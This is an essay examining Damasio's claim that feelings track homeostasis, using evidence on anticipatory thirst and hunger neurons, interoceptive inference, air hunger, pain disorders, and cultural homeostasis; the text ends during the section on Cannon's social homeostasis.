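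In a 2012 paper, Sterling argued that correcting errors after they occur is too inefficient to be the main method of regulation. If the body waited for feedback before adjusting to a change of posture, blood would already have drained from the head by then. Prediction makes such errors smaller and rarer. It also lets organs share resources. For example, the gut can give up some of its blood when the muscles are about to need it. Sterling held that the goal of regulation is survival and reproduction rather than a constant internal environment.

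### Did physiology need the word?

Critics reply that homeostasis always included anticipation. Cannon interpreted the extra blood sugar of a frightened animal as preparation for fighting or escaping. In 2004 the physiologist Roger Carpenter argued for keeping the single word "homeostasis", because engineers have long combined feedback with advance correction in the same control system.

Blood pressure may also be an unfair example, because it is partly a means of supplying tissues with oxygen, and the body can vary it to keep that supply adequate. A heating system can likewise have a target temperature even though it burns more fuel on a cold morning than on a mild afternoon.

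A classic experiment on alcohol, which lowers body temperature, shows that anticipation is compatible with a fixed target. In the experiment, which Keramati and Gutkin use to test their model, researchers injected animals with alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. On the first day, the animals' temperature fell markedly in the two hours after the injection, but over eight days this fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to counteract the cooling before it happened. After four sessions without alcohol, this learned response had weakened, and the next injection once again produced a larger drop in temperature.

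Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern in simulated agents whose temperature set point never changed. When the cue appeared, an agent could start warming up or do nothing. Its reward was the fall in drive over the next 24 hours, and it gradually learned to warm up. The critics therefore seem right that anticipation doesn't require a new concept of regulation. Sterling's separate claim about how much regulation depends on prediction matters more for feelings.

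The ninth day would be a good time to test what the animals feel, because a mistaken forecast of cooling had made their bodies too warm. They should have preferred a cool floor if pleasantness depends on present temperature, but a warm one if it depends on the forecast, like a patient whose fever is rising.

### Thirst neurons run ahead of the blood

Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded from thirst-promoting neurons in the subfornical organ, one of the structures in the lamina terminalis that sense the concentration of the blood. They used the same kind of glowing protein as Ran and colleagues and measured its glow through an optical fibre while mice drank.

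A night without water raised the neurons' activity. When five of these mice got water, activity began to fall at the first lick, and within a minute the neurons were strongly inhibited. The mice stopped drinking when activity returned to baseline. Blood samples from other mice showed no change in osmolality five minutes after the mice regained access to water. When the researchers used light to silence the neurons in dehydrated mice, the mice stopped drinking, then started again about two minutes after the light went off.

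Zimmerman and colleagues then varied what the mice experienced:

| What the mouse got | Activity of thirst neurons |
|---|---|
| Sight of water it couldn't reach | No change |
| Several hundred licks at an empty bottle | No fall |
| Water | Fell within a minute and stayed low |
| Very salty water | Fell at first, then rose again after about a minute |
| Cold, dry metal in the mouth | Fell |
| Food without water | Rose within 15 minutes, before the blood changed |

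The salty water makes dehydration worse, but for a minute the neurons responded to it as if it were a normal drink. Zachary Knight, who leads the laboratory, told Scientific American that the brain first gets a fast estimate from the mouth or throat. A slower signal from the gut confirms it a couple of minutes later.

The brain learns this estimate from experience. Liu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, used sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but its body absorbs no water. Thirst neurons still became less active, in proportion to the amount drunk, and stayed that way for tens of minutes. Water had to pass through the mouth to produce this effect, because licking or swallowing alone didn't. The effect weakened with repeated sham drinking. *The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a dissertation that applies the same method to food in rats, found that early fullness depends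 on detecting calories in the mouth, not just sweetness.

Thirst can also begin before the body is short of water. Mice drink heavily shortly before sleeping, although they are not dehydrated. *Circadian Rhythms of the Hypothalamus* traces this anticipatory thirst to neurons in the brain's central clock that send signals to the lamina terminalis.

### Hunger neurons respond to the sight of food

Hunger neurons respond even earlier than thirst neurons. AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus become active when an animal is short of energy, and activating them can make a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) fasted ten mice overnight and then gave them a pellet of chow. Within five minutes, the signal of AgRP activity had fallen by 37 per cent, and about 96 per cent of the drop came before the first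 bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect.

The signal fell further when the prospect of eating was better. Peanut butter lowered it by 54 per cent, or by 39 per cent when the mice could see and smell the peanut butter but not open its container. Peanut butter hidden under the cage, where they could only smell it, lowered the signal by 12 per cent, and that effect disappeared within eight minutes. When the researchers took chow away after two minutes, the neurons became active again, though much more slowly than they had quietened.

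Signs that food is unavailable have the opposite effect. In *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025) took food away from mice at nightfall, when they normally eat most. AgRP activity rose within an hour, before the researchers could detect a significant change in ghrelin, insulin or leptin, hormones that signal the body's energy supply. In mice that had learned to poke a device for food, activity also rose after each poke that produced none. When the researchers inhibited a group of neurons that excite the AgRP cells, the rise after food removal came nearly two hours later.

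These neurons still respond to the body's actual state. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* describes slow changes in their firing, probably related to energy balance, as well as fast responses to food cues. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the neurons barely responded to chow when mice were well fed. Their activity seems to reflect both a present deficit and a prediction of whether food will soon relieve it.

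### Are these neurons measuring a feeling?

A drop in a mouse's neural activity is evidence about its feelings only if that activity is related to how the mouse feels. Nicholas Betley and colleagues tested this in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015). When they artificially activated AgRP neurons in mice, the animals learned to avoid flavours and places associated with the stimulation. Mice also learned to avoid cues associated with activation of thirst neurons. This suggests that activity in both groups of neurons is unpleasant, and that an animal feels relief when the activity stops.

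The interpretation is less certain for hunger. Chen and colleagues suggest that finding food may briefly relieve the sensation of hunger, which returns if the animal doesn't eat. But people often feel hungrier when they smell dinner, and the mice began eating just as their hunger neurons became less active. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* offers a different explanation. Stimulating these AgRP neurons before food was available made mice eat more for tens of minutes afterwards, apparently by making food more rewarding. On this account, the neurons' effect on appetite can continue after their activity falls, so the fall is poor evidence that an animal no longer feels hungry.

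Stimulating thirst neurons had no such lasting effect. During stimulation, mice with access to water licked 508 times on average, compared with 3 for controls. But an hour of stimulation before water was available did not change how much the mice drank later. Activity in these neurons therefore matches the urge to drink from moment to moment. People's thirst also fades before their blood changes, so the evidence that the feeling is predictive is much stronger for thirst than for hunger.

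### Interoceptive inference

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has proposed a general theory of this kind, called interoceptive inference. Signals from the body are noisy and ambiguous. A fast heartbeat, for example, might come from exercise, fear or a fever. Seth argues that because of this ambiguity, the brain continually predicts its bodily signals from a model of their causes, and that an emotional feeling is its current best explanation of those signals. The brain corrects this explanation using the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual signals.

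In the simplest version,

new estimate = prediction + w × (signal − prediction),

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how reliable the signal is compared with the prediction. Suppose that the brain predicts a stomach fullness of 2 on some scale and receives a signal of 8. If w is 0.25, the new estimate is 3.5. If w is 0.75, it is 6.5. The same stomach could therefore feel nearly empty or fairly full, depending on how much weight the brain gives to the signal. The brain can also reduce the error by changing the body to match the prediction, for instance by speeding up the heart.

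The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and the neuroscientist W. Kyle Simmons proposed in 2015 that cortical regions that help control the viscera, including parts of the anterior cingulate and the front of the insula, send predictions to the middle and rear of the insula. Cells there would compare the predictions with signals from the body and send back the errors. The front of the insula would then issue predictions as well as receive the increasingly refined reading of the body that Craig described.

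Damasio describes two routes to feeling: the brain usually maps the body from signals the changed body sends, but it can also use a shortcut, the as-if body loop. Interoceptive inference reverses this relation. In this theory, the brain always generates the map from within and uses signals from the body to correct it.

### One drink, two accounts

Suppose someone's blood osmolality has reached 295 mOsm/kg. The line that Hughes and colleagues fitted to thirst ratings predicts that this person will rate their thirst at about 5 centimetres. They then drink a litre of water. If the water spreads through 42 litres of body fluid, it will eventually lower their blood osmolality to about 288, which corresponds to a rating of about 1.5 centimetres. Two minutes after the drink, however, their blood osmolality is still close to 295.

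If thirst is a readout of the blood's present state, the rating should still be about 5. Damasio could reply that a thirsty person feels more than the state of the blood. The drink has wet a dry mouth, so a map of the present body has changed. Oral cooling alone can inhibit thirst neurons, which partly supports this reply. But in sham drinking, water passes through the animal's mouth every time, and its effect on thirst still weakens as the animal learns that no rehydration follows. This suggests that changes in the mouth are not the full explanation.

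Whether interoceptive inference better explains the quick relief of thirst after a drink depends on which state the brain is estimating. A good model of digestion would predict that the blood is still concentrated two minutes after a drink. The signal from the blood would then match the prediction, and the brain's best estimate of the body's present state would still be "dehydrated". To explain the relief, the theory needs the further claim that the feeling follows a forecast of the body's future state. Barrett links interoceptive predictions to allostasis, which concerns future needs, but estimating the body's hidden present state is a different task from forecasting its future one.

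With that addition, the theory explains the effect of the drink well. Water in the mouth changes the forecast to about 288, and thirst falls. Signals from the gut then confirm or correct the forecast. If the drink was salty, an error signal restores the thirst, as seems to happen in Zimmerman and colleagues' mice.

However, the forecast seems to include only water already on its way through the body, not water the person expects to drink. Someone holding a full glass of water stays thirsty even though they can be almost certain that they will soon be hydrated, and the sight of water did not affect the mice's thirst neurons.

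The delight of the first sip needs a further explanation, because a sip of 20 millilitres would lower the blood's concentration by only about 0.14 mOsm/kg, and thirst by less than a millimetre on the rating line. *Temporally and Spatially Distinct Thirst Satiation Signals* reports that drinking released dopamine in mice, but water delivered straight to the gut did not, although it reduced the activity of thirst neurons. Dopamine isn't a measure of pleasure, but the result suggests that the reward of drinking and the quenching of thirst depend on partly separate processes.

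### The insula keeps track of both

The brain needs information about the body's present state to discover when its predictions are wrong. Livneh, Sugden and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex*, found signs of both present and predicted states in the insula of mice. As hungry or thirsty mice ate or drank, the background pattern of activity changed gradually, following the body's return to balance. A cue for food or water briefly shifted the activity towards the pattern that accompanies satiety.

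The researchers then activated hunger or thirst neurons in mice that did not need food or water. The mice responded to cues by seeking food or water again, but the insula's background activity still indicated that they were sated. Prilutski and Livneh (2022), in *Physiological needs*, conclude that this activity reflects the body's condition independently of behaviour or subjective experience.

This is awkward for the idea that feeling arises whenever the brain maps the body's present state. If the artificially stimulated mice felt thirsty, their feeling didn't match the insula's accurate map of the body. But nobody knows what the mice felt. Damasio could also say that the relevant map is in the brainstem, which the experiment didn't record. The human insula may behave differently, too. Becker and colleagues found that the right posterior insula responded less to water the more their volunteers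 had already drunk.

Predictions in the insula affect the body. *Insular cortex predictions regulate glucose homeostasis* (Litvak, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a burst of insular activity just before a meal is essential for the early release of insulin and for normal control of glucose after the meal. That is good causal evidence for interoceptive prediction, but insulin release isn't a feeling. Neither is the release of vasopressin, which *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes circuits adjusting in response to eating and drinking, before the blood changes. Prediction therefore can't be what makes a bodily process felt, and neither can mapping.

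In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms tries to use uncertainty to explain which kinds of regulation are felt. He argues that feeling occurs in contexts the organism has not predicted, where falling expected uncertainty is pleasant and rising expected uncertainty is unpleasant. This would explain why we feel the need to find water, which may require choices, but not the release of vasopressin, which doesn't. It explains thirst at home less well, because someone who knows exactly where the tap is can still feel very thirsty.

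### How much of this can Damasio accept?

Damasio can accept much of the predictive account. A forecast of the body's internal state is still a representation of it, so it fits Singer and Damasio's definition of feelings. The brief shift in the mouse insula towards a sated pattern looks much like Damasio's as-if body loop. The thirst experiments show two safeguards against relying for too long on a simulation of having drunk. Gut signals provide a check on each drink within minutes, and the brain learns to discount a signal that repeatedly proves false.

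Damasio and Carvalho's loop, in which thirst ends once the brain maps the restored state of the blood, also needs changing, because thirst stops long before the blood is restored. So does Singer and Damasio's requirement of "significant deviations" if mice feel thirsty before sleep, since they would do so without such deviations.

Damasio's claim about content therefore needs more revision than his claim about valence. Thirst can be about the body's water without measuring how much the body contains now. When thirst fades after a drink, it shows that regulation is going well, because the person has drunk enough and the water only has to be absorbed. Damasio and Damasio's phrase "faring well or not so well" describes this better than the comparison to a fuel gauge.

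This view also explains why thirst tracked the blood's concentration so closely in the salt-infusion trials. The salt entered through a vein, so the volunteers had no taste of water or signal from the gut to suggest that relief was coming, and their predicted state was probably close to their present one. Researchers could test this by letting volunteers drink during an infusion while adjusting the drip to keep the blood's concentration constant. If thirst still fell after each drink, the fall could not reflect a change in the blood. The relief should also gradually disappear if volunteers learned over many sessions that drinking no longer diluted their blood, as it did in the sham-drinking experiments.

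## What about feelings that do not match how the body is doing?

Damasio states his second claim most boldly in *Why Your Biology Runs on Feelings* (2018), where he calls the alignment of pleasant and unpleasant feelings with good and bad ranges of homeostasis "a verified fact". This is close to true for thirst and warmth. But people can feel fine while their blood is dangerously low in oxygen, and suffer terribly with no injury. Some mismatches do little to weaken the theory, because a generally reliable signal can fail, but others suggest that feelings track something besides homeostasis.

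### Air hunger and the missing oxygen

Air hunger is the urge to breathe that grows as someone holds their breath. *Air hunger* (2021) describes it as a warning of failing gas exchange (taking in oxygen and getting rid of carbon dioxide). The feeling is much more sensitive to carbon dioxide than to oxygen. According to *Acute dyspnea in the emergency department*, healthy people become uncomfortable when the pressure of carbon dioxide in their arteries rises by only 4 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) from its normal value of about 40. The pressure of oxygen, normally 80 to 100 mmHg, has to fall below about 60 to cause discomfort, even when experimenters restrict how much people can breathe.

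Akoumianaki, Vaporidi and colleagues (2021), in *Happy or Silent Hypoxia in COVID-19*, explain how breathlessness arises. The carotid bodies in the neck detect low oxygen and excite the breathing centre in the lower brainstem, which also responds to carbon dioxide. The centre sends commands to the breathing muscles and a copy, known as corollary discharge, to the cerebral cortex. This copy produces breathlessness whatever made the centre more active, and expansion of the lungs reduces the feeling. Roughly speaking, people feel air hunger when the brainstem commands more breathing than the lungs deliver.

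Low oxygen produces only a weak urge to breathe, or air hunger. In experiments by Moosavi and colleagues, volunteers with an oxygen pressure of 40 to 45 mmHg who could breathe freely rated their air hunger below 15 per cent of the scale. Even when the researchers held breathing at its resting level, half the volunteers reported no strong air hunger. The response to low oxygen also fades within about a quarter of an hour. Fast breathing weakens it further by removing carbon dioxide, and a drop of about 10 mmHg in carbon dioxide almost abolishes it.

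Akoumianaki and colleagues calculated what this could mean for a hypothetical patient with COVID-19 pneumonia:

| | Early, lungs slightly stiff | Later, lungs very stiff |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide pressure | 30.0 mmHg | 33.5 mmHg |
| Breathing the brainstem calls for | 16.0 litres a minute | 35.2 litres a minute |
| Breathing achieved | 14.8 litres a minute | 12.8 litres a minute |
| Shortfall | 1.2 litres a minute | 22.4 litres a minute |
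| Expected feeling | Little or no breathlessness | Severe breathlessness |

Patients with COVID-19 could have dangerously low oxygen without feeling short of breath. *The Fundamentals of Respiratory Physiology to Manage the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites an early study from China in which only 18.7 per cent of 1,099 hospital patients reported shortness of breath, though 41 per cent needed extra oxygen. Journalists called this "happy hypoxia" and were probably wrong to treat it as a peculiarity of the virus. *Silent Hypoxia in COVID-19* found that patients with COVID-19 felt more breathless than patients with other lung diseases at similar oxygen pressures, and cites a study of 20,133 admissions in which 71 per cent of patients were short of breath.

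Carbon monoxide can deprive the body of oxygen without making a person feel suffocated. The carotid bodies respond to the pressure of oxygen in the blood, not to the amount the blood carries. Carbon monoxide takes oxygen's place on haemoglobin, so the blood carries less oxygen, but the pressure stays near normal. Victims often get a headache and nausea, which they may mistake for flu.

People can also feel relief when the body's state has not improved. In 1954 the physiologist Ward Fowler had people hold their breath for as long as they could and then breathe a mixture low in oxygen and high in carbon dioxide. Their blood gases did not improve, but moving their lungs relieved them enough to hold their breath again.

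A pilot in a leaking cabin runs short of oxygen but breathes out carbon dioxide freely, and he may feel cheerful until he passes out. Damasio told Nautilus that people short of oxygen gasp and race about because the brainstem detects the shortage. That doesn't fit the pilot, though it does fit someone who is choking, whose carbon dioxide is also rising.

Air hunger is also a problem for the first claim, that the content of a feeling is a state of the body. A copy of a motor command is not a map of the lungs or a measurement of the blood. Robert Banzett and colleagues completely paralysed volunteers, ventilated them by machine and raised their carbon dioxide. The volunteers still felt air hunger, though they could not move any breathing muscle. James considered whether we feel the brain's outgoing commands and concluded that we do not, but he seems to have been wrong about air hunger. Damasio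 could call the copied command an as-if map of breathing, but he would need evidence that the brain simulates the body in this case.

### Damage without pain

Some people never feel pain. In 2006 James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and their colleagues described children with this condition from three families in northern Pakistan. One boy earned money by walking on burning coals and putting knives through his arms, and he died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof. The children could feel touch and tell hot from cold, but they had bitten their tongues and broken bones without feeling pain.

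The cause was a fault in a single protein, a sodium channel called Nav1.7. When heat, pressure or an irritant reaches the ending of a pain fibre, it produces a small change in voltage. Nav1.7 amplifies this change until it is big enough to start a nerve impulse. Without working channels, little or no signal leaves damaged tissue, so a person can be injured without feeling pain. Other mutations make the channel open too easily. In people with inherited erythromelalgia, these mutations cause burning pain in the feet and hands after mild warmth, such as from a pair of socks, even though the warmth does no damage.

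The brain has no pain receptors. Balduzzi points out that a stroke can destroy a large area of cortex painlessly, while a small lesion on the pathways that carry bodily signals can cause severe pain. His simulated body behaves similarly when he removes its receptors or drives them artificially.

People often cannot feel early tumours either. A tumour grows from the body's own cells and may excite no pain fibres until it presses on a nerve, blocks a duct or inflames the tissue around it. Our ancestors could not have removed a small tumour, so even a reliable feeling of having one would not have helped them, and natural selection would not have favoured it.

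These cases are evidence against the idea that feelings track the body's condition in general, but they are compatible with the narrower idea that feelings track conditions the body can sense and behaviour can correct. The injuries that accumulated in the children who felt no pain are good evidence that pain normally protects people.

### Pain and pleasure without a matching cause

After an amputation, many people feel pain in the missing limb. A phantom hand may seem clenched, with its nails digging into the palm. Cut nerves in the stump can fire spontaneously, and neurons in the spinal cord and brain can stay overexcited, so the pain has real causes. The person really is in pain, but would be wrong to take it as information about the hand, which is no longer there.

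Opioid drugs produce a more dangerous mismatch. Heroin and morphine act on receptors that normally respond to the body's own opioids. They relieve pain and can cause intense well-being, but they suppress the breathing centre in the brainstem. They also reduce air hunger, so a person can feel comfortable while failing to breathe, which by Damasio's standard is a collapse of regulation.

The body can produce a mild mismatch between feeling and physical condition by itself, even when it is working normally. In Damasio's account of a wound, the injured tissue releases an opioid that numbs the pain while repair is still under way, so the pain decreases before the damage does.

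Cocaine blocks the removal of dopamine and related transmitters from synapses. It can make someone feel powerful and energetic while it narrows the arteries of the heart and raises blood pressure. People may keep taking it partly because of what Berridge calls "wanting" rather than pleasure, but the first rush is pleasant for many users.

Artificial sweeteners are a milder example. They activate sweet receptors on the tongue but supply almost no energy. In 2020 Charles Zuker's laboratory reported that mice offered sugar water and artificially sweetened water drank both at first, but within two days drank almost only the sugar water. The laboratory traced this preference to sensors in the gut that signal sugar's arrival through the vagus nerve. As with the thirsty animals whose drinks never reached the blood, a slower signal corrects a quick one. The correction is incomplete in people, many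 of whom enjoy diet drinks for decades.

### Pain that does not distress

People with pain asymbolia say that a pinprick hurts but don't mind it. They may smile during the test and make no effort to withdraw. In *Evaluativist Accounts of Pain's Unpleasantness*, the philosopher David Bain stresses that they also ignore threats that cause no pain, such as spoken ones. The philosopher Colin Klein adds in *Imperativism* that patients have been indifferent to a raised hammer and an approaching truck. He infers that they have stopped caring about their bodies.

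When Klein was 13, doctors gave him morphine for a badly broken ankle. He still felt the pain, but it seemed to have nothing to do with him, and he didn't care about the coming operation either. He predicts that anyone whose pain fails to motivate them will also have some wider detachment of this kind, so a single patient with such pain and a normal fear of other dangers, such as trucks, would refute him.

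Klein attributes asymbolia to damage to the insula. But Roger, a patient who had lost nearly all of his insula, still found ice water extremely painful, so insula damage can't be sufficient to cause asymbolia.

Asymbolia suggests that the brain can represent an injury without making the experience unpleasant, so Damasio needs to explain content and valence separately. He could answer that patients with asymbolia lack part of the bodily response to injury, so they have less to feel. Researchers could check this by measuring heart rate and sweating during a pinch. If the response is normal and the patient still isn't distressed, the brain's map of that response can't be enough to make the experience unpleasant.

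The patients are also evidence that the unpleasantness of pain is useful. Unlike the children with faulty sodium channels, they detect the pinch, but Klein reports that they too are at risk of injury. Detection alone evidently doesn't protect them, though they are indifferent to everything else as well, so it is hard to tell how much of the risk comes from their indifference to pain.

### Grief, curiosity and music

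A widow may have normal blood chemistry and still feel worse than ever. Damasio replies that sadness does affect the body. It activates the hypothalamus and pituitary gland, and the resulting stress hormones can damage blood vessels and muscle. Physical disease can activate the same system and release dynorphin, a molecule that lowers mood. He also says that the happiness of love and friendship improves health.

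This connects grief to the body, but in the wrong order for a readout. The death causes the grief, which then harms the body over weeks or months. The blood vessels are still undamaged when the news arrives. If a feeling counted as accurate because it later caused the bodily state it reports, no misery could be inaccurate.

Finding a bodily change also does little to confirm the reply, because almost every emotion changes the body in some way. A hard run raises stress hormones too, but many runners feel wonderful afterwards. To make a testable prediction, Damasio would have to specify which bodily change makes grief painful and expect the pain to ease when doctors block that change. If it didn't ease, he would have to count that against the theory and not use the as-if body loop to explain the result away.

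Curiosity and delight in music are even harder to explain as readouts of the body's state. Someone may badly want to know how a novel ends without needing anything the answer could supply. Exploring the world may have helped our ancestors survive, which would explain why curiosity exists but not what bodily state it reflects. Delight in music doesn't reflect an obvious bodily need either. It can come with goosebumps, but so can fear, so goosebumps can't explain why music is pleasant.

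Damasio writes that feelings inform us about "basic homeostasis or the social conditions of our lives". Including social conditions is sensible, since bereavement is a disaster in someone's social life whatever the state of their body. But by including them, Damasio concedes that the body's condition is only one of the things that valence can track.

### When is a mismatch only an error?

A defender can say that feelings respond to proxies that were reliable enough in the environment where feelings evolved. The philosophers Brian Cutter and Michael Tye have a theory of this kind. As Bain sets it out, an experience represents a condition if, in that ancestral environment, people had the experience when and only when the condition was present, and because it was present.

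Air hunger can miss a lack of oxygen, but the signals behind it usually work well enough. When someone chokes or is held under water, oxygen falls as carbon dioxide rises, so either gas would do as a warning. Haemoglobin is still about 90 per cent full at an oxygen pressure of 60 mmHg, so a warning before that point would usually be unnecessary. Anyone who knows how the sensors work can predict that they will fail to detect carbon monoxide. Sweetness was similarly a good sign of energy when it came from fruit and honey.

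But one can excuse any failure by saying that our ancestors lived differently. Our ancestors had strokes and tumours too, and people have lived in thin mountain air for thousands of years. The reply explains a failure only if researchers can identify the proxy, show that it tracked the harm in natural conditions, and predict where it will fail.

Another defence is that a signal can be false and still have the function of representing something. A compass beside a magnet points the wrong way, but it is still an instrument for finding north. Many errors may even be a sign of good design. Suppose that ignoring a real danger costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. An animal should then respond whenever the probability of danger, p, satisfies

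100p > 1 − p,

or p greater than about 1 per cent. At that threshold, roughly 99 alarms in 100 are false. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle.

If every match counts as success and every mismatch as misrepresentation, no observation can count against the theory. Researchers need independent evidence that a feeling has this function, such as what happens to people who lose the feeling. That evidence is good for pain, but nobody has shown that people who don't grieve regulate their bodies worse. The defence also weakens the theory, because Damasio presents it as a verified fact that feelings align with homeostasis, not just that they are *supposed* to.

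### Reproduction against the body

A deeper problem is that natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes, and a healthy body usually, but not always, helps with that. The male antechinus, a small Australian marsupial, mates so intensively during one short season that stress hormones destroy his immune system and he dies. Nobody knows what he feels, but if he enjoys sex, the pleasure leads him away from homeostasis.

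The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposes in *On Valence* (2023) that valence represents adaptive value, meaning value for survival and reproduction. He includes food for the hungry, water for the thirsty, orgasm, and other people's admiration among the things whose value natural selection has fixed. His view easily explains why parents suffer when they see their child hurt, although their own bodies are unharmed.

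Damasio's wider definition of homeostasis already includes reproduction, but that doesn't resolve the conflict between reproducing and staying alive. If regulation means both, the dying antechinus is doing very badly at staying alive and very well at reproducing, and the theory doesn't predict whether he should feel bad or good.

Carruthers' view also has mismatches. Sex with contraception is still pleasant, and he too would have to explain that by past conditions. But the two views predict different mismatches between valence and bodily need. If selection shaped valence for reproduction, valence should match bodily need closely for thirst and breathing, where what helps survival also helps reproduction, and less closely for lust, parental care and status. The cases above seem to fit that pattern better than a general alignment between valence and the individual's homeostasis.

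### A command or a verdict?

Klein thinks hunger is a command to eat and pain is a command to protect part of the body, whereas the word "readout" suggests that feelings provide information. According to Bain's review of Klein's *What the Body Commands*, Klein reasons that an injured animal needs motivation, and information alone might not move it to act. Unlike a reflex, such a command leaves people some choice about when and how to comply, but little choice about whether to comply.

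The surgeon Paul Brand found that people easily ignore information. He gave gloves and shoes with pressure sensors to patients who had lost feeling through leprosy. The sensors set off lights or buzzers, but the patients disregarded these warnings when they were busy. When he used electric shocks instead, they switched the system off before doing anything that would trigger it.

Klein's view that feelings such as pain are commands accounts for several mismatches. A command can't be false, so phantom pain is an intelligible command to protect a hand, even though the amputee can't carry it out. Patients with asymbolia still receive the commands but no longer accept their authority. The view also fits air hunger, which high carbon dioxide, low oxygen, acidic blood and exercise can all cause. A person can't tell the cause from the feeling, but the required action is always to breathe.

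Bain, Cutter and Tye think that a pain represents a bodily condition, and that its unpleasantness is the representation of that condition as *bad for you*. For Cutter and Tye, "bad" means tending to interfere with the body's proper functioning. A pain is more unpleasant because it represents the condition as worse. On this view, phantom pain misrepresents the body, and people with asymbolia represent an injury without representing it as bad for them.

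Bain objects that commands don't motivate by themselves. A child can order you to stand up without giving you any inclination to do it, and you may obey a police officer because you don't want to be arrested. In *What makes pains unpleasant?*, he argues that an unpleasant pain gives a person a reason to act, and that an evaluation can explain this better than a command can. Someone lifts a hand out of scalding water because the hand seems to be in a bad state. Klein can reply that people accept their body's commands because they care about their bodies, but then much of the motivation comes from the caring.

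The evaluative view has its own difficulty. A cut is more dangerous where there are more bacteria, but the same cut may hurt just as much in a clean room. Critics therefore say the pain responds to the cut, not to its badness. Cutter and Tye reply that cuts cause pain because cuts of that kind harmed our ancestors, so their answer again relies on the past.

The two views are partly compatible. Klein separates pain from suffering, and notes in *Pain vs Suffering* that mild hunger makes people eat without being unpleasant. Carruthers points out that Klein offers no theory of what makes pain feel bad, so Klein's command theory can't replace Damasio's account of valence.

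Other philosophers, Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward, treat valence itself as a command, roughly "less of this experience!" Carruthers objects that people often can't stop looking at a gruesome accident, even though the experience is horrible. He also argues that the brain represents valence mainly in networks such as those linking the ventral striatum and amygdala with the orbitofrontal cortex, rather than in regions that plan movement. This supports the evaluative view more than it supports Damasio's, because he looks for feeling in regions that map the body.

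Damasio's theory fits the evaluative view better on the whole. He calls feelings "providers of information", and a feeling can be wrong about whether the body is faring badly. He also insists that feelings grip their owner and force attention, which is closer to Klein's view, but in his terminology the command to eat or drink belongs to the drive, while the feeling registers how things are going. This division works well for hunger but badly for air hunger, where the feeling seems to come from a copy of the command itself.

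## Can homeostasis explain culture?

Damasio thinks feelings led people to invent medicine, law, religion and art, much as thirst leads them to water. In *Self Comes to Mind* he called the outcome sociocultural homeostasis and credited it with the decline of violence in recent centuries. *The Strange Order of Things* made culture its main theme. Damasio counts flourishing as part of homeostasis, so an invention can serve homeostasis by making life better, even if nobody's survival is at stake.

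The idea predates both books. In a postscript to *Descartes' Error*, Damasio wrote that the immune system, the hypothalamus, part of the frontal cortex and the American Bill of Rights "have the same root cause". He later told the journalist Nathan Gardels, in *The Biological Origins Of Culture*, that he found *Descartes' Error* timid.

### From a feeling to an institution

In Damasio's account, a feeling alerts people to trouble or opportunity, and because it is unpleasant or pleasant, they want to act on it. They use reasoning, language and what others have taught them to invent a response. They judge the response by how they feel afterwards, so practices that relieve suffering tend to last. The Marginalian's *An Evolutionary Anatomy of Affect* quotes a passage from his 2018 book in which feelings motivate the inventions and "stay on to check the results". Law might begin with the fear and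 indignation that follow a theft, and religion with grief. Music may begin with pleasure, since people who enjoy singing together will probably do it again.

Damasio makes a modest claim, that feelings motivate people to invent cultural practices and help them decide which to keep, and a strong one, that cultures are themselves homeostatic systems. He told Gardels that governance has "precisely the same goal as homeostasis" and that cultural practices are "actually new devices of homeostatic regulation". But when Gardels asked whether critics would accuse him of reducing culture to biology, Damasio replied that the origins of cultures differ from their outcomes, which defends only the modest claim.

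Several reviewers liked the ambition of *The Strange Order of Things*. The novelist John Banville called it a "fresh and daring effort" in the Guardian, according to Penguin Random House's page for the book. The novelist Siri Hustvedt admired Damasio's willingness to go beyond neuroscience and tell the story of mind and culture through a single theory. *The messy biological basis of culture*, another favourable review, suggests that neuroscientists' emphasis on language may have hidden the role of feelings. That possibility is a good reason to take the modest claim seriously, but it doesn't support the strong one.

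### Medicine, from toothache to hospital

According to Damasio, the body's response to a wound fights infection and dulls the pain, but it can't remove a rotten tooth. Someone with toothache therefore looks for help, and perhaps somebody gives them opium. The pain fades, they use opium again, and their neighbours copy them. Over many generations, people train as healers, write down remedies and build hospitals, where most of the staff have never felt the pain they treat.

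The history of surgery supports part of this account. In October 1846 a Boston dentist, William Morton, publicly demonstrated that ether could make surgery painless, and within months surgeons across Europe were using it. Joseph Lister's antiseptic method, published in 1867, prevented deadly infections, but surgeons took decades to accept it. The surgeon Atul Gawande points out that ether relieved pain that everyone in the room could see, and made the surgeon's work easier because the patient stopped struggling. Lister's method killed germs that no one could see, its benefit came days later, and the carbolic acid it used burned surgeons' hands. The practice whose benefit was felt immediately spread faster, although the two methods also differed in how much work and new theory they required.

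But feelings can be a poor guide to whether medicine works. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at his Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the death rate among mothers fell from about 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June. Mothers couldn't feel that they had avoided an infection, but Semmelweis knew the washing worked because he counted deaths. Bloodletting lasted for some two thousand years, partly because many patients recovered afterwards anyway and credited the treatment.

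Damasio could reply that Semmelweis counted deaths because they distressed him. That is plausible, but it means that Semmelweis was motivated by his feelings and used arithmetic to check the result.

### Cannon's plan for a stable society

Cannon connected homeostasis with society long before Damasio. Early in *The Wisdom of the Body*, he suggested that the body's ways of staying stable might hold lessons for other organisations, "even social and industrial". He developed the idea in the book's 20-page epilogue, which he also published separately as *Relations of biological and social homeostasis* (1932). There he compared a country's roads, railways and trade with the blood and lymph that supply the body's cells.

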